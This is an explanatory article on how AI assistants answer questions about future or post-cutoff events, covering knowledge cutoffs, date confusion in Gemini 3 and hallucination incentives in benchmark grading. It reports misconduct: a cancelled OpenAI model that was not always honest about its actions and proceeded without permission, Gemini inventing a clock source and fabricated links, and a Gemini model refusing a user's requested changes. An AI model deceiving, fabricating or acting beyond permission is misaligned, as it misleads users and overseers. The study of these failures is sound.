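# How AI assistants should answer questions about scheduled or rumored future events

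## What makes questions about future events hard to answer?

People ask AI assistants about events that have yet to happen, such as when a phone goes on sale, when a tax rule takes effect, or what a company will present at its next conference. An assistant has to reply immediately, using material that is older than the question, whereas an encyclopedia can leave such events out until they are over.

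### The basic terms

A language model, the program inside an AI assistant, gets most of its knowledge from training on text such as books, websites and news articles. All of that text, including anything about future events, was written before the training data ends. If an article from spring says a product will launch in autumn and the training data ends in summer, the model can learn from training that the launch was planned, but not whether it happened.

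A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant through post-training, the later training stages that use example answers and rewards. Post-training mostly shapes how an assistant answers. It can make the assistant admit ignorance more readily or sound more certain, but it is a poor way to add knowledge of recent events.

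An assistant can receive information newer than its training data. The system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation, often includes today's date. Without the date, a model has to guess it from its training data, and models often guess wrong. Many assistants can also search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. This can fill the gap after the training cutoff if the assistant runs a search and the pages are correct and up to date.

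A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question. "What colors does the new model come in?" has one if there is no new model. Abstention means declining to give the requested answer, saying it is unknown, or correcting the question. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. If a well-calibrated assistant calls each of a hundred launch dates 80 percent likely, about eighty of those launches should happen on the stated date.

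### How firm is the event?

The support for a future event ranges from an official date to nothing. An event's status is the strongest support that exists for it, and there are five possible statuses.

- Scheduled: the body responsible has published a date. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, will double the price of the "ultrafast" mode of its model GPT-6.2 Astra on March 1, 2027, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory.
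- Announced: the body responsible has confirmed the event but given no date. On August 7, 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a model called Astra was on its way and that it was expanding safety tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
- Reported: an identifiable news outlet says the event is planned, citing its sources. In September 2026 *Fortune* wrote, on the word of several people familiar with the plans, that OpenAI would preview a model called GPT-6 Cyber within days; Reuters' *OpenAI to preview GPT-6 Cyber within days, Fortune reports* (2026) passed the story on.
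- Rumored: the claim circulates without an identifiable source. In June 2026 there was detailed talk of a GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's own documentation still listed GPT-5.5 as its latest flagship, as eWeek noted in *GPT-5.6 Rumors* (2026).
- Unsupported: nobody has made the claim except the person asking. To invent a case, a user wants to know what time GPT-9 launches on Friday, and no company, newspaper or forum post has ever mentioned such a launch.

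Reported, rumored and unsupported events are all unconfirmed, meaning that the body responsible has not confirmed them.

Whether an event is scheduled or rumored is a separate question from how likely it is, because a company can cancel a scheduled event and a rumor can turn out to be exactly right. A rumor is also still a rumor when it is detailed. The GPT-5.6 rumors were unusually specific, and eWeek concluded that either the release was close or the people talking had no idea what they were talking about.

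A question about a future event can also combine confirmed and unconfirmed claims. By late August 2026, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra existed. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *OpenAI 9月放大招* (2026), identified Astra as the code name of GPT-6 and called it the most anticipated product of OpenAI's developer conference, which it expected on September 29. It also reported leaks that the model had up to ten trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Neither the model's size nor its appearance at the conference was confirmed. The outlet also asked GPT what OpenAI would present and published the list for readers to bet on, which added a model's guesses to the web pages about the event. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, almost four weeks before the conference.

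None of the five values describes an event that is in the model's future but the user's past. If a model's training data ends in August and a user asks in October about the September conference, the conference is already over. The user may be asking about something they watched, bought or read about that morning, while the model has at most some old text in which people look forward to it.

AI assistants are normally in use months after their training data ends. TrustList gives May 18, 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released six months later, on November 17, so the model's training data did not cover its own release. When eWeek checked on June 22, 2026, OpenAI's documentation gave GPT-5.5 a cutoff of December 1, 2025, nearly seven months earlier.

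### One question, three right answers

The history of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how these difficulties combine. OpenAI released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). On September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* first reported that there would be no GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zeff (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), the company had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, aiming for October, but dropped it after internal tests. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*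 presents as the company's new frontier model.

OpenAI had apparently never told the public about the October launch, and the public seems to have learned of the plan and its cancellation from the same news story. Zeff described October as something the company had planned. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which seems to be the Reuters story, attributes the October date to the *Journal*. Two fuller accounts, Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) and the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, mention no earlier announcement either.

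Suppose a user asks "When does GPT-6.1 Astra come out?" at three different times. The last column shows how a model would likely answer if its training ended in August 2026 and it couldn't search the web.

| Time of the question | Right answer | Answer from August's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | OpenAI has announced no model of that name. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. | There is no record of a GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has a model called Astra on the way and has slowed its release for safety tests. |
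| October | It will not come out. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the release. | The same as in September. |
| December | It never came out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. | The same as in September. |

The correct answer changes twice after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the model keeps giving the same one. In early September, its answer is nearly correct. It misses the release of GPT-6 Astra but includes everything the public could know about GPT-6.1 Astra. By December, it is a stale answer, one that was right at the knowledge cutoff but has since become wrong. It describes Astra as still awaiting release, although OpenAI has by then released two models with that name.

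A less careful assistant could read the same August material, assume the confirmed model would launch at the expected conference, and answer "September 29". That would be a fabricated date, meaning a specific date that no source supports, because the August reports tied the conference to GPT-6 and not to any GPT-6.1. If the assistant had instead guessed "October" in early September, the guess would have matched OpenAI's private plan. It would still have been a bad answer, because the assistant had no grounds for it and a user who relied on it would have waited for a launch that never came.

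October is the hardest month for an assistant that can search. Most of the coverage describes a cancellation, but *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) describes likely delays ahead of an upcoming launch. Someone who read only that article would still expect the launch. The cancellation is better supported because OpenAI confirmed it and, as Zeff reported, the company would instead work on improving the safety of future models. An assistant has to weigh the evidence behind each page rather than count or average the pages.

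Even an accurate page can mislead readers about when events happened. The Milwaukee Sun dated its article October 3, but the text places the *Journal*'s report "earlier in the day" and describes OpenAI's developer conference as upcoming. Both details fit September 28. An assistant that relied on the October 3 date would place the cancellation five days late and say the conference was upcoming when its expected date had already passed.

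By December, an assistant that knows about the October plan and gets the correct date from its system prompt might make a subtler mistake. It could conclude that GPT-6.1 Astra must be out because October is over. But a past date in a plan shows only that someone planned the event for then. To learn whether the event happened, the assistant needs a source written after that date. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), for example, names GPT-6 Astra as the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, with nothing in between.

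### Two opposite errors

Suppose two users write to the August model in December. One wants help moving a project to GPT-6.1 Astra, the other to GPT-6.2 Astra. Neither name occurs in the training data, and both look like natural successors to a GPT-6 code-named Astra. But OpenAI released only one of them, which developers can use for $8 per million input tokens (word fragments).

An assistant can present an unsettled event as settled, as when it explains how to move to GPT-6.1 Astra, invents a release date, or repeats a rumor as a company's plan. The user then makes plans around a product that will not arrive. An assistant can also deny something that has already happened, as when it replies that there is no GPT-6.2 Astra. A user who has that product open on their screen may then stop trusting the assistant on matters where it is right.

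A developer who has seen too many invented launches may add a rule to the system prompt telling the assistant to treat any product missing from its training data as nonexistent. The assistant then correctly rejects GPT-6.1 Astra, but it also denies the existence of GPT-6.2 Astra and every other product that has appeared since August, and there will be more of these the longer the model stays in service. After enough complaints, the developer may reverse the rule and have the assistant take the user's word for anything recent. The assistant then accepts GPT-6.2 Astra, but it also accepts GPT-6.1 Astra and the GPT-9 that supposedly launches on Friday. Researchers have studied this acceptance of false premises as a weakness in its own right.

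A little arithmetic shows why neither rule can win. Assume that an assistant must either accept or deny each product name that it cannot find in its training data, and that nothing in the question or the data separates the real products from the unreal ones. Let *a* be the share of such names that it accepts. Since it cannot tell the two groups apart, it accepts the same share of each. It therefore wrongly denies a share 1 − *a* of the real products and wrongly accepts a share *a* of the unreal ones, and the two error rates always add up to 1:

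(1 − *a*) + *a* = 1

An assistant that accepts 90 percent of unknown names, whether or not the products exist, wrongly denies only 10 percent of the real products but wrongly accepts 90 percent of the nonexistent ones. A stricter instruction, or a post-training reward that penalizes only one of these errors, raises or lowers the acceptance rate, but the two error rates still add up to 100 percent.

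Real conversations are easier than this because the two groups usually differ in some way. A user may paste in release notes or describe what the product did yesterday. The assistant can use today's date to judge how much could have happened since its cutoff. A web search can settle the question. Each of these brings the sum of the errors below 1 by adding information, which a rule about tone or caution cannot do.

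The assistant can also abstain instead of accepting or denying the user's premise. It can reply that it has no record of the model and that OpenAI may have released it after August. That reply is true for both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but it doesn't help either user much. Always abstaining would also withhold good answers. OpenAI's ultrafast mode gets more expensive on March 1, 2027, and any assistant that has that date should give it to a customer who asks about next year's costs.

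## How does a model know today's date?

A language model has no clock, and its parameters don't change after training, so it must either be given today's date as text or guess it.

### Where the date comes from

A model usually gets the date from its system prompt. When a conversation starts, the developer's software reads the date from a computer clock and writes it above the user's first message. The model treats that line like any other text, and if the software has an old date in it, the model gets that date.

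The model can also get the date from a tool, which is a program it can call during a conversation, such as a web search or a function that returns the time. This works only if the developer has connected the tool and the model calls it.

The same model can therefore have the date in one product and lack it in another. In April 2025, a developer using Google's Gemini 2.5 noticed that its reasoning described dates in 2025 as far in the future. The exchange is in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). When the developer told the model that it was April 3, 2025, its reply gave the date as April 3, 2024, "according to my internal system clock and calendar data". The model has no such clock, and apparently took the day and month from the conversation, supplied the year itself, and made up the source.

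Other users in the thread explained that the Gemini app has tools that can find the date, while AI Studio, Google's site for developers, has none unless the user turns them on. One user disagreed, because the model in AI Studio had known the date a few days earlier. Another user described losing time to the wrong year while looking for the cause of a Windows server fault. The assistant kept blaming the fault on a wrong system date before the user realized that the assistant itself had the date wrong.

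### The year a model assumes

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) examines what a model's guess at the date consists of, using two measures of the year the model treats as current.

One measure uses grammar. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and looked at its probabilities for the next word. People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will", so the tense shows where the writer stands in time. For each year *y*, the researchers added up the probabilities of "was" and "were" (past) and those of "is", "are" and "will" (present or future). The tense-implied year is the first year in the tested range at which the present and future forms win:

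tense-implied year = first *y* for which P(past, *y*) < P(present or future, *y*)

Suppose a model gives the past forms 70 percent and the other forms 25 percent after "In 2022 there", but gives the past forms 40 percent and the others 55 percent after "In 2023 there". If the past forms are also more likely in every earlier year, the model's tense-implied year is 2023. The five verb forms together took over 90 percent of the probability on average, so the measure leaves little of it out. Other sentence patterns, including some with the verb before the year, showed a similar shift from past to present.

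The other measure, the stated year, comes from asking the model directly. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", then averaged the years the model gave and rounded the result. Base models, which have not gone through post-training, are poor at answering questions, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is".

The tense-implied year was a good guide to the knowledge cutoff of base models, missing it by an average of 0.85 years across 13 models. It matched the cutoff year exactly for four models, was one year off for seven and was two years off for two. An earlier method, which looks for the month whose version of a set of documents the model predicts best, missed by an average of 2.71 years on the same models. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the tense method's average error to 0.75 years. More than half of that error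 came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose implied date was January 2029, five years too late.

Eight of the nine models that missed the cutoff year guessed too early a year. One likely reason is that people write much of the text about any given year before that year ends, in the future or present tense, and the past-tense text accumulates later. An uninformed guess tends to fall at or before the cutoff, but users always ask their questions after it.

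### Two years from two stages of training

A model acquires its tense-implied year and its stated year at different times. The Stanford researchers could track this in OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the training data and intermediate versions. OLMo 2 trains first on a large collection of web text, then on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. The smallest model's tense-implied year was 2021 after the first collection and 2023 after the second. Counts of how often each year appeared with each tense in the training text moved in the same direction, which suggests that the model learns this year from ordinary writing. Post-training barely changed the tense-implied year.

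The same small model gave a consistent year only after post-training began. Before that, its answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6 percent. After the first step of post-training, which is training on example answers, it answered 2023 every time, with a probability of 60 percent.

To find what caused the change, the researchers removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data. The retrained model gave the same year for every prompt, but the year was 2021. When they shifted all the years in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by almost exactly as much. Training on question answering made the model consistent, and the years in the example answers largely determined which year it gave. A model's confidence about the year is therefore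 weak evidence that the year is right.

The two measures also depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found that a single direction in the model's internal activity at the year in the prompt controls the tense. When they copied its value from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, the tense usually changed to match. They found nothing comparable for the stated year, which depended on different parts of the model as the wording and format of the question changed.

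Van Adrichem's team also tried to infer the year from models' answers about events, with poor results. In one test, they asked for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Summer Olympics or the British prime minister. Two OLMo 2 base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for only 4 percent of the prompts. They gave a real but outdated answer for 81 percent and a made-up one for the remaining 15 percent. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54 percent of the questions and made up answers to 5 percent. So a model whose grammar fits 2023 can still name an officeholder or champion from several years earlier, even when its training data contains the newer one.

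### What happens when the prompt gives the date

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how reliably a model uses a date in its system prompt. They told the smallest OLMo 2 model "The current year is" followed by a year, repeating the test for every year from 1900 to 2250. With standard post-training, the model stated the right year in 50.7 percent of cases and was off by 6.8 years on average. A version whose post-training examples had included a line with the year was right in 94.6 percent of cases, with an average error of less than half a year.

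The verb tense barely changed with the year in the prompt. In the better version, the year implied by the tense matched the prompt for six of 351 years (1.7 percent) and always fell between 2019 and 2030. A model can thus report the year in its prompt correctly while its verb tenses still fit the period of its training data.

The researchers repeated the test on nine newer models from two families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

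| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense-implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Larger models are not always better at stating the year. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model stated nearly every year correctly, while the Gemma model more than twice its size got fewer than a third right. Three Qwen models always followed the prompt when asked for the year, but two of them almost never followed it in their grammar.

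Fine-tuning also did not reliably make the model's stated year match the year implied by its verb tense. The researchers fine-tuned the small OLMo 2 model on examples with shifted years, using eight target years. The stated year moved to within a year of each target, but the tense-implied year matched the target only once. It came close for some later targets and stayed at 2020 for all four targets in the past.

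They also tried weight editing, which alters a small, selected part of the model's numbers. An edit aimed at the stated year matched all eight targets exactly but left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the tense brought the tense-implied year to within six years of every target, but the model still gave the year as 2022 or 2023 when asked. With 2058 as the target, for example, the first edit produced a stated year of 2058 and a tense-implied year of 2022, while the second produced a stated year of 2023 and a tense-implied year of 2060.

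The split may be much narrower in deployed assistants. The date in an assistant's prompt is normally only a year or two after its training data ends, and never 1900 or 2250, so most of the 351 target years are unrealistic. One of the eight targets that the paper lists individually, 2029, is fairly close to the model's 2023 cutoff, and there the prompt moved both years to 2029.

The study measured verbs and years, and it also did not test whether the split causes wrong answers about events. It could, for instance if a model that has the right date still writes that a conference "will" take place when it ended last month. But a model that picks the wrong tense after "In 2025 there" might still work out that a conference is over.

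### Wrong years in Google's search results

In late May 2025, some of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave the year as 2024. Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) collected examples of this and other date errors on Thursday, May 29. One Overview answered the question "Is it 2025?" by giving the year as 2024 and the date as May 28, according to "a calendar". Another both confirmed and denied that it was 2025. Asked whether it was Tuesday, an Overview gave the right date but the wrong weekday, Wednesday. One of the answers cited a source for the day, but the link led to Google's home page, which did not mention the day.

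Google had fixed the answer about the year by May 30, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025). A spokesperson told the site that the company uses such examples to update its systems and was working on an update for "this type of issue". Neowin's *Google AI Overview finally admits that it's the year 2025* (2025) pointed out that Google did not explain the cause. The fix did not always work. TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) reported getting the right year most of the time, and suggested that the fix was manual because the correct answers referred oddly to "the provided information".

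AI Overviews draw on web pages, so these errors show that web access alone does not give a model the date. Most facts on a web page stay true for a while, but a sentence giving the current year becomes false at the next New Year, and the page may stay online for decades.

In January 2026 the Overviews got a related question wrong, whether 2027 was next year. On January 7, Storyboard18's *Google AI Overview wrongly states 2026 is next year, Elon Musk reponds* (2026) described a screenshot in which the answer gave 2026 as next year, which would have been right a week earlier. Firstpost's *‘2026 is next year’* (2026) covered the same error that day. About a week later, Landymore (2026), in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, still got a wrong answer, and a stranger one. It correctly gave the current year as 2026, but put 2027 two years away and named 2028 as next year. Landymore's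 article includes no response from Google.

Other companies' assistants made the same mistake. The free version of ChatGPT, running the 5.2 model, first denied that 2027 was next year, then corrected itself. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same. Its first, wrong answer included the full date, Thursday, January 15, 2026, so it clearly had the date but failed to use it. "No, 2027 is two years away" was correct throughout 2025, so the models may have repeated an outdated answer before doing the subtraction, although nobody has confirmed this. ChatGPT and Claude corrected themselves because they kept writing and the contradiction appeared in their own text, while the Overview left the same contradiction uncorrected.

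Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, answered Landymore's question correctly. Later that month, Google made it the default model for AI Overviews worldwide (Search Engine Roundtable, *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally*, 2026). That change may have fixed this error, but Gemini 3 had its own problem with dates.

### When Gemini 3 took the present for fiction

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on November 18, 2025, and the model would not accept that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) covered the episode. Karpathy showed the model news articles, pictures and search results, but it dismissed them as fakes, claiming that small details proved they were AI-generated. He then noticed that the Google Search tool was off. Once it was on, the model searched for itself and accepted the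 year. Karpathy also suspected that this early version had an outdated system prompt.

Missing information would be enough to explain that conversation, but a model can also misjudge the date when it has been told it. On November 18, 2025, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter on recent events in AI, was using Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction, with the correct date in the system prompt. In its visible reasoning, a lightly condensed version of what it works through before answering, the model treated the date as being in the future, the newsletter as fiction, and GPT-5, an OpenAI model that had been out for months, as unreal. None of this showed in the edits Blair received.

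Three months later, the problem was still common enough that the blogger jefftk could produce examples on demand in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had described the 2026-dated news reports it found as looking like "alternate reality or satire". Asked about the leading AI models, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative.

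Giving a model the correct date may not help if the model doesn't accept it as real. When asked about the vice president hosting a podcast, one model noted in its reasoning that the prompt set the current time to February 12, 2026, and counted this as further evidence that the whole situation was a test. The date was correct and the search results were real, but the model treated both as fake.

In another example, jefftk asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. The assistant considered whether the system clock was wrong, then settled on the idea that the user wanted a forecast written as current news. An assistant that assumes this may present predictions as real events, or the reverse. In jefftk's experience, the final answers were nearly always reasonable, and the main drawback was the time and computation spent on elaborate hypotheticals.

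People who relied on Gemini for practical work sometimes fared worse. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, raoul (2026) reported showing the model a picture of a program's log with dates in 2026. The model treated the dates as a bug, tried to fix it, and would not make the changes raoul had asked for. Another user suggested stating the date in the prompt. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026) describes a similar problem in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, where Gemini offered to add references about a war to a user's website. None of the links worked because the model had made them up, and its explanation was that 2026 was in the future. The Gemini app gave the same user current, working links.

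### Why Gemini doubts the date

The simplest explanation is old training data combined with missing tools. It fits Karpathy's conversation and probably the AI Studio complaints. It cannot explain every case, because Blair's system prompt had the right date and jefftk's model had both the date and fresh search results.

Blair suspected that Google had trained Gemini too heavily on tests, making it too ready to treat any situation as one. That would explain why its reasoning often mentioned simulations and hypothetical scenarios. A reader of jefftk's post wondered whether the cause was training against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. A model trained to treat strange claims in such material as suspect could end up treating the news the same way. Both explanations are plausible guesses.

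Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, described experiments on what it calls date confusion in an informal research update. The team measured date confusion with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. It fine-tuned copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same set of 10,000 prompts, using different example answers for each copy. The copy trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion, while the copy trained on answers from the training data of Olmo 3, an Allen Institute model, did not. The results, including those with answers from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, supported the conclusion that the behavior comes largely from the example answers.

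This also limits how much the Stanford findings can explain. All the copies started from the same base model, with the same associations between years and tenses. If an outdated sense of the year from pre-training were enough to make a model doubt documents from 2026, the copy trained on Olmo's answers should have doubted them too. Old training data may still be necessary for the confusion, but something in Gemini's answers seems to turn it into disbelief.

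The experiment does not show how the disbelief first arose, because the model that wrote the example answers already had it. Prompts that mention dates made up only about 5 to 10 percent of the set. Using Gemini's answers for only these prompts was enough to produce the confusion, and using Olmo's answers for only these prompts was enough to prevent it. But when the team deleted these prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the others, the confusion hardly changed. The team thinks the behavior fits so well with the rest of Gemini's answers that the trained model picks it up from them anyway.

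The same experiments found that the problem persisted after the first Gemini 3 models. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher rate of date confusion than the copies trained on its answers. Models from other developers may have the same problem to some degree. A reader of DeepMind's update informally compared Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and found that the Gemma models treated dates as false, but not much more often than Qwen did, though a check of three models can't establish how common the behavior is.

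In the meantime, developers can state the date more forcefully. Tabbit, a third-party site, reproduces instructions that Google offers developers for Gemini 3 Flash. They tell the model to follow the date it has been given when it writes search queries, and that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. They also include the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year", which the developer's software has to update every January.

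## Why do assistants give dates that nobody has announced?

Suppose a company has confirmed a product without giving a date, and an assistant tells a user that it launches on October 14. If the assistant searched the web, it may have copied the date from an unreliable page. Otherwise, the date came from the model itself, which may have learned to guess during training, may be repeating a plan that the company has since changed, or may be overconfident about a period that its training data doesn't cover.

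### How pre-training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the main argument about guessing. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, which includes a made-up date. In its opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn.

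"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces the problem to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text stops making spelling mistakes. Birthdays don't, so training on a million of them doesn't help the model predict another person's, but it still learns that a date comes after "was born on".

The researchers proved that such errors are hard to avoid even if every training document is correct. They compared writing an answer with the easier task of checking one. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half false. The model sorts the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then:

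error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − *v*/*e* − δ

The term *v*/*e* is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. It is tiny for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the proportions in real text, and pre-training pushes it toward zero. So a model that can't distinguish the right birthday from the wrong ones will often give a wrong one.

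A second result puts a number on this for facts without a pattern. The error rate of a pre-trained model should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. The reason is a method of Alan Turing's for estimating what a sample has missed: if many facts have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. The full bound subtracts a few corrections:

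error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a billion training examples (*N*), the two middle corrections together subtract about one percentage point, which lowers the 20 percent to about 19 percent, minus δ. With only a million examples, they subtract more than 12 points, so we can conclude little about small collections from the result.

### How grading keeps the guesses

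Post-training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They examined ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its instructions suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with factual errors. The researchers compare the models to students in an exam, who will write "September 30" when they remember only that something happened in autumn.

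Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and to charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Take a release date that the model would guess correctly with a probability of 0.2. Under ordinary grading, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should guess. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and guessing earns

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2.2

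The 2025 paper prints the cost at this target as 2, but its own formula gives 3. The same guess fares as follows at the other targets that the paper suggests:

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

Guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is higher than the target. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since built on the paper with training that rewards calibration.

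The way a test is graded can change which model ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 3 and an abstention scored 0, o4-mini would average −2.01 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.56.

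In April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument in *Nature* with new experiments, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and told the models how the scoring worked. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was larger, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

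The researchers also tried having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so developers who watch accuracy have a reason to leave it out. When the question included an explicit penalty of 1 point per error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

### Why a launch date differs from a birthday

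Kalai's birthday is a fixed date recorded in some document, but an unannounced launch date isn't in any public text, and the company may not have chosen it yet. The share of facts seen once estimates how many more facts further reading would reveal, so it doesn't apply to a date that no amount of reading would reveal.

The theory's definition of truth is also odd for this purpose. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, a "fact" is a statement that belongs to the range of documents the training data comes from. By that standard, an unannounced date is a hallucination even if the product does launch that day. This suits the term "fabricated date", which also covers lucky guesses. The 2025 paper instead assumes that every question has one correct answer, fixed in advance, so a lucky guess would count as valid.

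Tests are also unlikely to reward fabricated launch dates directly. If no date exists when the test takes place, the right answer is "no date has been announced", and a competent grader would give that a full point and any date zero. The calculation with 0.2 works only if someone grades the answer after the launch. So the habit of guessing would have to carry over from questions that do have answers, such as birthdays and past elections. That is plausible, but neither paper tests it on future events.

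Launch dates are also easier to guess than birthdays. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a company has released a phone every September for years, "September" is a sensible guess for the next one, and users are more likely to believe it. The two-answer safeguard would probably catch fewer of these guesses, because a model that relies on the company's past releases will output "September" both times.

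Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever a search finds no confident answer, and a search for an unannounced date should find none.

### Objections to the argument

A post on the forum LessWrong, *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, raises several doubts about the 2025 paper. The writer had read only the abstract and introduction, and acknowledges that the rest of the paper might answer these doubts.

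One doubt concerns the graders. Post-training relies on human raters and on reward models, which are programs that learn to imitate the raters' judgments. If a grader doesn't know when a product comes out, an answer with a precise date can look better than an honest "unknown". The model could then learn to say what convinces graders, even where it has the information to do better, and changing the scores for abstention wouldn't fix that. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports part of this objection, reporting that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit the preference. The *Nature* version mentions that language models used as judges sometimes accept wrong answers, but its main argument is about the scoring rule.

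According to the post, the leading models hallucinate less than they used to, even as their benchmark scores keep rising. If developers trained only for the benchmarks, the models should have kept guessing. In a 2026 repeat of the birthday question, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both declined to give a date. DeepSeek's current model still invented one three times in a row, and again with extended reasoning turned on, but it answered "I don't know" when the prompt offered that option.

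That last result suggests that the model had some usable signal that it didn't know the answer, but gave a date anyway because the requested format called for one. A user who writes "Just give me the release date" may have the same effect. The improvement in the other two models is consistent with the claim that scoring matters, since developers may reduce hallucination for other reasons and accept a lower score. But it shows that a few changes in a developer's priorities can reduce hallucination considerably before the main benchmarks change.

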